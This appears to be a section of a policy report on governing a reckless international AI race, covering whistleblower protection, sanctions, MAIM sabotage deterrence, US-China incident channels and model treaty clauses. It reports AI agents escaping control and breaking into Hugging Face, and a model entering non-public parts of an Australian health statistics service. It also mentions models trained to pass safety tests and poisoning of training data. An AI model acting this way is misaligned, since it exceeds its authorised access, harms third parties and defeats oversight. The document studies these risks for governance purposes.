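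The evidence that staff can slow AI development is weaker. Altman told reporters the day after the statement appeared that AI development needed pacing, according to Axios, and Amodei's six-week delay came after Coxon's resignation. But both men acted after the break-ins by AI agents, which had alarmed the companies directly. American companies may also find it legally risky to agree on a slower pace. Felstead (2025) warns that US competition law may deter laboratories from testing models jointly or sharing safety information, even when this is clearly beneficial.

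### Protecting people who speak out

Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 signed anonymously, even though their companies' leaders had signed or endorsed the statement. Presumably many more would keep quiet if their employer disagreed.

American staff have gained some protection. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose their shares for criticising the company. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Neither change would protect an employee who revealed classified information about a government project.

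A Chinese engineer who speaks out takes a greater risk than an American one. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19, even though he had not spoken to foreigners. China's laws on espionage and state secrets are broad enough to cover an engineer who tells an outsider that a laboratory cancelled its tests. Silence from Chinese developers is therefore poor evidence that they are content, and a petition signed by a thousand Americans does not show that Americans care more.

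A treaty should require each government to let laboratory staff report skipped tests and suppressed risk estimates to a neutral body. Staff would need an exemption from secrecy laws for safety records, but not for the model's design. The treaty should also ban retaliation, including through pay, shares, visas and prosecution.

The rival government needs its own rules, because its praise can endanger the developers it praises. If B's foreign minister quotes an engineer at A's laboratory by name, A's police may conclude that the engineer is a spy. B should ask for the test records that the engineer described and not mention the engineer. It should also keep its intelligence officers away from safety conferences, because recruiting even one delegate would give A good reason to keep all its scientists at home.

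### When rivals shared safety methods

Governments have helped distrusted rivals handle dangerous technology before. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a thief or a disobedient officer could not set one off. The United States also stood to benefit from Soviet locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. That December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safeguards in a public speech in Michigan. He shared the idea, but the United States kept the circuits and codes secret. Soviet weapons later had coded locks too. It is unclear how much American openness contributed to this, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers.

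After Chernobyl, companies that ran nuclear power stations in the East and West met in Moscow in May 1989 and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. They shared incident reports, visited one another's plants and later sent teams of foreign engineers to review them. They withheld the reviews from the public so that operators would be frank.

No Soviet-designed reactor has had a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl since, though changes to the reactors themselves are probably much of the reason. But the secrecy also kept people living near a badly run plant from reading its review. The Japanese company that ran Fukushima was a member of the association when its reactors melted down in 2011, and the association afterwards made its reviews broader and more frequent.

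The most ambitious case is cooperative threat reduction, which the US Congress began funding in December 1991 as the Soviet Union collapsed. The United States paid for equipment and contractors to destroy missiles, bombers and submarines and to guard nuclear material. From 1994 an international centre in Moscow also paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills to other governments. Both sides withheld their warhead designs, and Russia kept Americans out of its most sensitive plants. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. Russia ended most of the remaining cooperation in 2014, after its annexation of Crimea badly damaged relations with the West.

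Russia in the 1990s was short of money and hardly racing anyone, so this success may not carry over to two rich rivals. The case of the locks is closer to that of A and B because the arms race was then at its height, and it is also the case in which the United States shared least.

### Safety help and capability help

A lock makes a warhead safer without making the explosion any bigger. Safety and capability are often harder to separate in AI methods, such as training a model to follow instructions. Before B shares something, it can ask whether A would want it even if A did not care about safety at all. If so, sharing it makes A's system more capable, even if B calls it safety help.

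| What B might share | Would a careless A want it? | How B should share it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a software flaw through which models have escaped | Slightly, as a means of attack | Tell the software's maker first, then every developer at once |
| Test of whether a model evades control | No, though A could train its model to pass | Publish the method and leave the exact questions with a neutral tester |
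| Faster way to run required tests | Yes, because it saves time | Give it to every racer at the same time |
| Training method that makes models follow instructions | Yes | Only in return for something B can check |
| Computing power for safety tests | Yes, because A could train on it | Let A run its tests on machines that a neutral body controls |

Faster tests are especially valuable. In the worked example, a state that cuts corners alone gains 20 from its better chance of winning and loses 18 through the extra risk. Suppose a quicker test halves the time that careful states lose, so that skipping it raises the chance of winning by only 10 points. A state that cut corners alone would then be 8 worse off, so it would run its tests without any threat of punishment. A technique that made untested systems less dangerous could have the opposite effect, because skipping the tests would be less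 risky.

Critics will still say that help subsidises the race. Critics of threat reduction similarly argued that Russia could spend what it saved on new weapons, and they had some evidence. In 1999 congressional auditors found that a related American programme had paid some scientists still working on Russian weapons. Congress had foreseen part of the problem, and the 1991 law required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to spending its own money on disarmament and to forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs.

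The worked example shows how much help B can give A and still come out ahead. If A cuts corners and B does not, B's expected payoff is 6. If A runs its tests too, B's expected payoff is 44. Suppose B's help raises A's chance of winning by five points whatever A does with it, which lowers B's expected payoff by 5. B should still offer the help if there is more than about a 13% chance that it will persuade A to run the tests. If A would take the help and carry on as before, B should not offer it. B therefore needs to be able to check what A does, which is why the help should come in instalments.

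### Whom to sanction and whom to help

A government dealing with developers in a rival country could decide in this order:

1. **Warn everyone about immediate dangers.** Blacklisted companies should hear about an escape route as well, because a system that escapes from them can harm anyone.
2. **Find out who made the decision.** Travel bans and frozen assets should fall on those who ordered or approved the skipped tests. Staff who objected should be exempt, but B should not announce their names.
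3. **Match the treatment to the conduct.** A laboratory that is building a weapon should get no chips and no help beyond warnings. One that did not know the danger should get methods and training.
4. **Offer a reckless laboratory a trade.** It gets computing power or a licence after it runs the skipped tests in front of neutral observers, and loses them if it skips another.
5. **Say what would end each sanction.** "Run these four tests and show us the results" gives managers a reason to comply. A blacklist with no exit does not.

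Sanctions would target the officials at A's laboratory who saw both risk figures and cancelled the tests. The scientists who calculated the figures could still travel and publish. The laboratory would get the trade.

The American chip rule already requires licences, so it could work this way with little change. Washington could tell Moonshot that it will consider a licence for overseas computing power if independent testers examine the company's next model for signs that it could escape control. DeepSeek has already arranged such testing for one of its models. Officials who think any Chinese computing power is a military threat would refuse, and they would be right to refuse a company that builds weapons. Flatly refusing other companies gives up one of the few ways to influence how they test their models.

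Some officials will want to end all contact with the rival's developers, since conferences and joint projects give spies an opening. The United States has tried this with Chinese nuclear scientists. From 1994, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories worked together on guarding and keeping track of nuclear material, and in July 1998 they demonstrated a joint system in Beijing. The programme ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American weapon designs. The fear of theft had some basis, but American scientists lost one of their few ways to see how China protected its material.

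A state can restrict the goods it sells to a rival's developers without cutting off conversation with them. American export rules generally do not cover published research, so a laboratory can publish a safety test that Zhipu's engineers can then use, but private technical advice to a blacklisted company may need a licence. B can also refuse to sell chips to A's laboratory and still give the laboratory's scientists visas for a conference on testing. The scientists will be under orders to say little, but B may still learn which tests are new to them.

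## Choosing a response and writing it into an agreement

Suppose B learns that A has cancelled its tests but has not yet used the system. B can still prevent the harm, and what it does next depends largely on what it thinks A intends.

If B thinks A intends harm, it can threaten A, impose sanctions or sabotage the project. If B thinks A does not understand the danger, it can offer testing standards, technical help and an agreement to warn each other when something goes wrong. Neither approach suits a state that intends no harm and already has the tests.

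The third option is a graduated response. B notifies A that certain tests are missing, gives it a fixed period to run them, has inspectors watch, and imposes the heaviest penalties only if A refuses. Meanwhile, B holds back its own system so that A does not fall behind by testing. This response fits A's conduct much better than a threat or an offer of help, but it is more complicated.

### Deterrence by sabotage

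*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of the threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

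According to the argument, if A races to superintelligence, B's survival is in danger whether A loses control of it or keeps control and can then impose whatever it likes. B therefore has the same reason to stop the project in both cases and doesn't need to work out which one it faces. A knows this, so it should expect sabotage and not race.

Sabotage is also much easier than defence. Hackers can quietly degrade a training run, and insiders can tamper with the data. A government could bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage and covert sabotage. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Their model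 for the lower rungs is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

They believe that this standoff already exists and that governments only have to recognise it. To keep it stable, they want rivals to explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance and build large data centres far from cities. They also think a state can use the threat of attack to demand inspections, which would spare data centres that only run ordinary consumer services from attack.

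Treating both dangers alike has an advantage for B, which does not have to prove what A intended, but it creates a problem for State A. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk of losing control near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Even if A ran every test, its system's 2% risk would be more than 6,000 times that limit. A rival that applied Compton's limit would sabotage A at 2% as readily as at 8%, so testing would not protect A. Hendrycks and colleagues might well reply that nobody should build a system with a 2% chance of catastrophe. That is reasonable, but the threat of sabotage would then enforce a ban on building rather than encourage testing.

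### The critics and the replies

Most published criticism is about how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worried that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes relying on cyberattacks, which leave few visible traces, and making each side's escalation ladder common knowledge so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of an invasion. These two measures conflict somewhat, because an attack that leaves few traces is hard to explain to the victim.

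David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage should be triggered earlier. If rivals wait until AI systems are improving themselves, progress may be too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and colleagues set no precise trigger, writing that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk. That leaves the decision to the most nervous government.

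For State A, the most important objection concerns visibility. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that rivals could miss a breakthrough that needs few chips, or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy enough, because a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would give access to most companies. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it follows the rules. But a stolen conversation is poor evidence of whether a laboratory ran its tests properly, and the AI inspectors do not exist yet.

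Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), and the strongest part of their case is probably the comparison of deterrence with the alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary pause because militaries want the abilities that would trigger it, and because states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force. The point about military demand is persuasive, but the claim about treaties is too sweeping, since governments have kept many agreements that nobody would have gone to war over.

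### Whether threats reduce haste or increase secrecy

We can make a rough estimate using the worked example of the race. Suppose B's hackers have a 5% chance each month of destroying A's project, whether or not A is careful, and that A's tests take six months. Running the tests exposes A to an extra 26% chance of losing a project worth about 50 to it, an expected loss of about 13. The threat therefore raises A's gain from skipping the tests from 2 to about 15, which gives A a stronger reason to rush.

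Now suppose B attacks only if it learns that A has skipped its tests. Even if B would find out just one time in ten, A's expected loss from skipping them would be 7 (a tenth of its 70% chance at a prize worth 100). That exceeds its gain of 2, so A runs the tests. A threat therefore reduces haste if A can avoid the attack by being careful, and increases haste if it can't.

Secrecy is harder to fix. If A can reduce the chance of discovery from 10% to 2%, say by keeping its test records off the network and sending its foreign staff home, the expected loss falls to 1.4 and A is again better off skipping the tests. The threat works only while B can see what A is doing, so it also gives A a reason to hide it.

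Past strikes on nuclear reactors have led to both outcomes. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. Inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, and Syria does not seem to have tried again. Iraq had more money and more scientists than Syria. A state at the front of an AI race would have far more of both than Iraq did, so it would be more likely to respond to an attack as Iraq did.

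Covert sabotage could also make an accident more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest poisoning a rival's training data and corrupting its model's weights. If B did this to A's system, it might damage the system's safety training as well as its abilities. A could then deploy the system without knowing anything was wrong, and A's estimate of 8% would be too low.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

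The United States and China have so far chosen something close to the accident response. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) adds that their militaries are to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications.

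The American and Chinese governments use different names for the subject. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence throughout. More seriously, nobody has said what the channel is for. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

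The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he hoped the talks would prevent misunderstandings and lead to an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help a state that does not know how to test, but it would not help with State A.

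A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. They had not announced a date for the November exchange either, and it is unclear whether officials held one separately from the leaders' summit. The article also describes a June incident that a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia about. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that reports statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

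Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how this will work. Bessent's remarks, as AsiaOne reports them, contain nothing new about testing or about what counts as an incident. The pledge is worth having, but it concerns machines that start attacks, so a state can keep it and still skip every safety test on a civilian system.

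Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. So Washington is treating China both as a partner in guarding against AI accidents and as a country it suspects of misusing AI.

Earlier hotlines between the United States and China give little reason for confidence. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls went unanswered after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries also have a telephone link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice. China left the link unused during the Taiwan crisis of 2022 and the dispute over its balloon in 2023. A call that took two days to arrange would have been useless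 in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in about the same time.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue that such arrangements can survive bad relations if officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and both sides benefit. Their model is the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. An article in Lawfare argues for a hotline that covers civilian as well as military AI, which makes sense because the escapes so far have come from companies.

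State A would have nothing to report on this channel until its system had escaped, because a skipped test is not an incident. The governments could change that with little effort by agreeing to use the channel for questions about missing tests too.

### What the companies have agreed

Six American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) also signed voluntary commitments with Trump on 29 September, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors should check.

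The accord mainly assumes that the danger is an accident inside a company. An auditor with enough access could still discover that managers had dropped a test to beat a competitor, which the US-China channel could not do. But the accord covers companies, not governments, and an American laboratory that ran every test would have no assurance that a Chinese one was doing the same.

Amodei's call for a slowdown, on 12 September, comes closer to the real problem because it treats the pace of the race as a danger in itself. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) describes the statements by Amodei, Altman and others as new commitments. Anthropic has since delayed its own next training run, but nobody has promised to match that delay, and no outsider checks it. If Gan's model is right, rivals will only partly match one company's slowdown.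 Amodei has shown that a leading developer can tolerate a short delay, which weakens State A's excuse, but a company can't hold back a rival country.

### How a graduated response would work

International law already supports responding in stages. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured state may take countermeasures, meaning acts that would otherwise break its own obligations, to make the offender comply. It must normally first ask the offender to comply and offer to negotiate, although it can act urgently to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force. B could therefore suspend a technology agreement with A, but it could not bomb A's data centre unless it had a case for self-defence.

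A graduated response to a skipped test could have four stages:

1. **Notice.** A neutral body tells A which results are missing. A has seven days to produce them, and if it can't, it stops using and training the system.
2. **Restoration.** A has 60 days to run the tests. B holds back its own comparable systems for as long as A needs, up to the same limit.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors watch the tests and repeat some of them.
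4. **Penalties.** If A refuses or misses the deadline, the other states withhold chips and then wider trade, until A has run the tests.

The early stages are appropriate when evidence is weak. An inspector who has seen one warning sign, and is about 54% sure that A is cutting corners, can ask for the results without accusing anyone. A careful state answers in a week and loses almost nothing. Sanctions based on the same evidence would punish a careful state nearly half the time.

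A must stop work during the 60-day grace period, because otherwise it could use the time to finish the system. It should also face a penalty whenever inspectors catch it skipping a test, even if it then complies. Suppose inspectors catch a skipped test one time in ten, and a state they catch only has to run the test. By skipping, A gets 46 nine times out of ten and 44 otherwise, an average of 45.8, which is more than the 44 it would get by testing at the start. To make skipping worse than testing in this example, the penalty has to be more than 18. A state that reports itself would escape the penalty under the safe harbour.

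B's restraint is meant to weaken A's motive to cut corners, but in the worked example it is not enough, because A still gains 2 by cutting corners when B is careful. B could also threaten to skip its own tests if it catches A cheating. A's payoff would then fall from 46 to 8 whenever B caught it, so about a 5% chance of discovery would be enough to deter A. But carrying out this threat would raise the risk of catastrophe to 14% for everybody, including countries that have done nothing wrong. Withholding chips is a better penalty because it falls mainly on A. B's matching restraint is still useful because A can no longer say that testing would let B win the race. It may even be enough in the kind of race that Fudenberg and Koh describe, where each side does best by copying the other.

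Governments have handled a breach in this way before. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the Montreal Protocol's deadline for phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The other parties kept Russia in the treaty, asked for a timetable and regular data, limited its exports of the chemicals, and tied international funding to its progress. Russia stopped making chlorofluorocarbons, the main chemicals involved, at the end of 2000, about five years late. Russia was not racing anyone to make them, so A would be harder to persuade, and a five-year delay would be far too long for AI.

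### Three model clauses

The first clause follows the misuse framing:

> No Party shall develop or use an AI system in order to cause harm in another State. If a Party does so, the other Parties may suspend trade with it in AI chips and services.

State A complies with this clause because it intends no harm. If A had instead built its system to cripple B's power grid, the clause would apply, but only if someone could prove that purpose. A would evade it by calling the project defensive, which inspectors would find hard to disprove. If this were the treaty's only clause, it would also give B a bad incentive, because B could act against A's skipped tests only by accusing A of building a weapon.

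The second clause follows the accident framing:

> Each Party shall adopt safety standards for advanced AI systems and shall, on request, help other Parties meet them. If an incident with such a system may affect another State, the Party shall notify that State within 24 hours.

A has not broken the clause by ignoring its test plan, because the clause only requires it to *adopt* a standard, and the plan is one. If the system escaped, A would then have to warn every country at risk within a day. That could prevent a war by quickly telling a country whose system had attacked it, which Hugging Face waited five days to learn when agents attacked it. But A could evade the clause's first sentence by letting a minister waive any test, and the second by deciding that an escape was too small to affect anyone abroad.

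The third clause is for reckless racing:

> (1) A Party that trains an AI system above the threshold in Annex I shall run the tests in Annex II at the stages listed there and file each result within seven days. (2) A Party that receives notice of a missing result shall produce it within seven days or stop using and training the system. It shall then run the test before inspectors within 60 days. (3) While it does so, every other Party shall hold back its own comparable systems, for at most 60 days in any year. (4) A Party that skipped a test shall pay the penalty in Annex III, which rises each month until it runs the test. It may not cite fear of a rival's progress as a defence.

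State A breaks this clause on the day its first result is overdue, whether or not any harm follows. Nobody has to prove what its officials knew, although Annex III could set a higher penalty if they had seen the 8% estimate.

The third clause doesn't cover two dangers. After running every test, A could still face its 2% risk, or it could use the system to attack B. The treaty therefore also needs the limit on total risk and the clause against misuse, each with its own penalties.

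A would have several ways around the third clause. It could keep a system just below the threshold, train a model to pass the tests, or build another system in secret. The simplest way is to bargain for easy tests while diplomats are still writing Annex II, and B may be happy to agree because it has to run the same tests. Countries outside the race should therefore have a say in which tests the annex lists.

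Rivals could also abuse the notices. B might accuse a careful A to slow it down, but A would only have to send the missing result. If the dispute went further, B would have to hold back its own systems too. A state that is behind might deliberately skip a test to freeze the leader, but the yearly limit of 60 days and the penalty discourage this.

The bigger obstacle is political. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. An international body with the power to stop an American training run seems out of reach for now. The two governments could start with smaller steps, such as sending notices through the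 channel they have agreed to set up and choosing inspectors from countries both accept. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Signs that a response is failing

A fall in reported incidents may mean that laboratories have become safer, or that they have stopped reporting. Comparing what a state reports with what others discover helps distinguish the two. Suppose state A reports 12 incidents in one year and outsiders find three more. The next year A reports five and outsiders find six. The total has fallen from 15 to 11, but A is probably hiding more, because the share it reported itself has fallen from 80% to 45%.

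| Sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders discover a growing share of incidents | States fear punishment for reporting | Widen the safe harbour and reduce penalties for prompt reports |
| Laboratories move to secret or military sites, or stop their staff from travelling | Fear of sabotage or theft | State publicly that a project which passes inspection will not be a target |
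| Every notice goes from one state to the other | One side is using the clause as a weapon, or really is the only one cutting corners | Have a third country put the same questions to both |
| States pass every test, but their systems still cause incidents | The tests are too easy, or models have learned to pass them | Replace the tests and keep the new questions secret |
| Calls on the incident channel go unanswered | A political quarrel has spread to the channel | Test the channel every week with routine messages |
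| A state has run the missing tests but sanctions continue | The sanctions have become a way to win the race | Make them expire automatically when inspectors confirm the results |

Complaints need the most care when they are all against one state, because they may be true. If that state is the only one skipping tests, equal numbers of complaints against each side would be a sign of bad inspection. Inspectors should therefore examine the evidence behind the complaints and not just count them.
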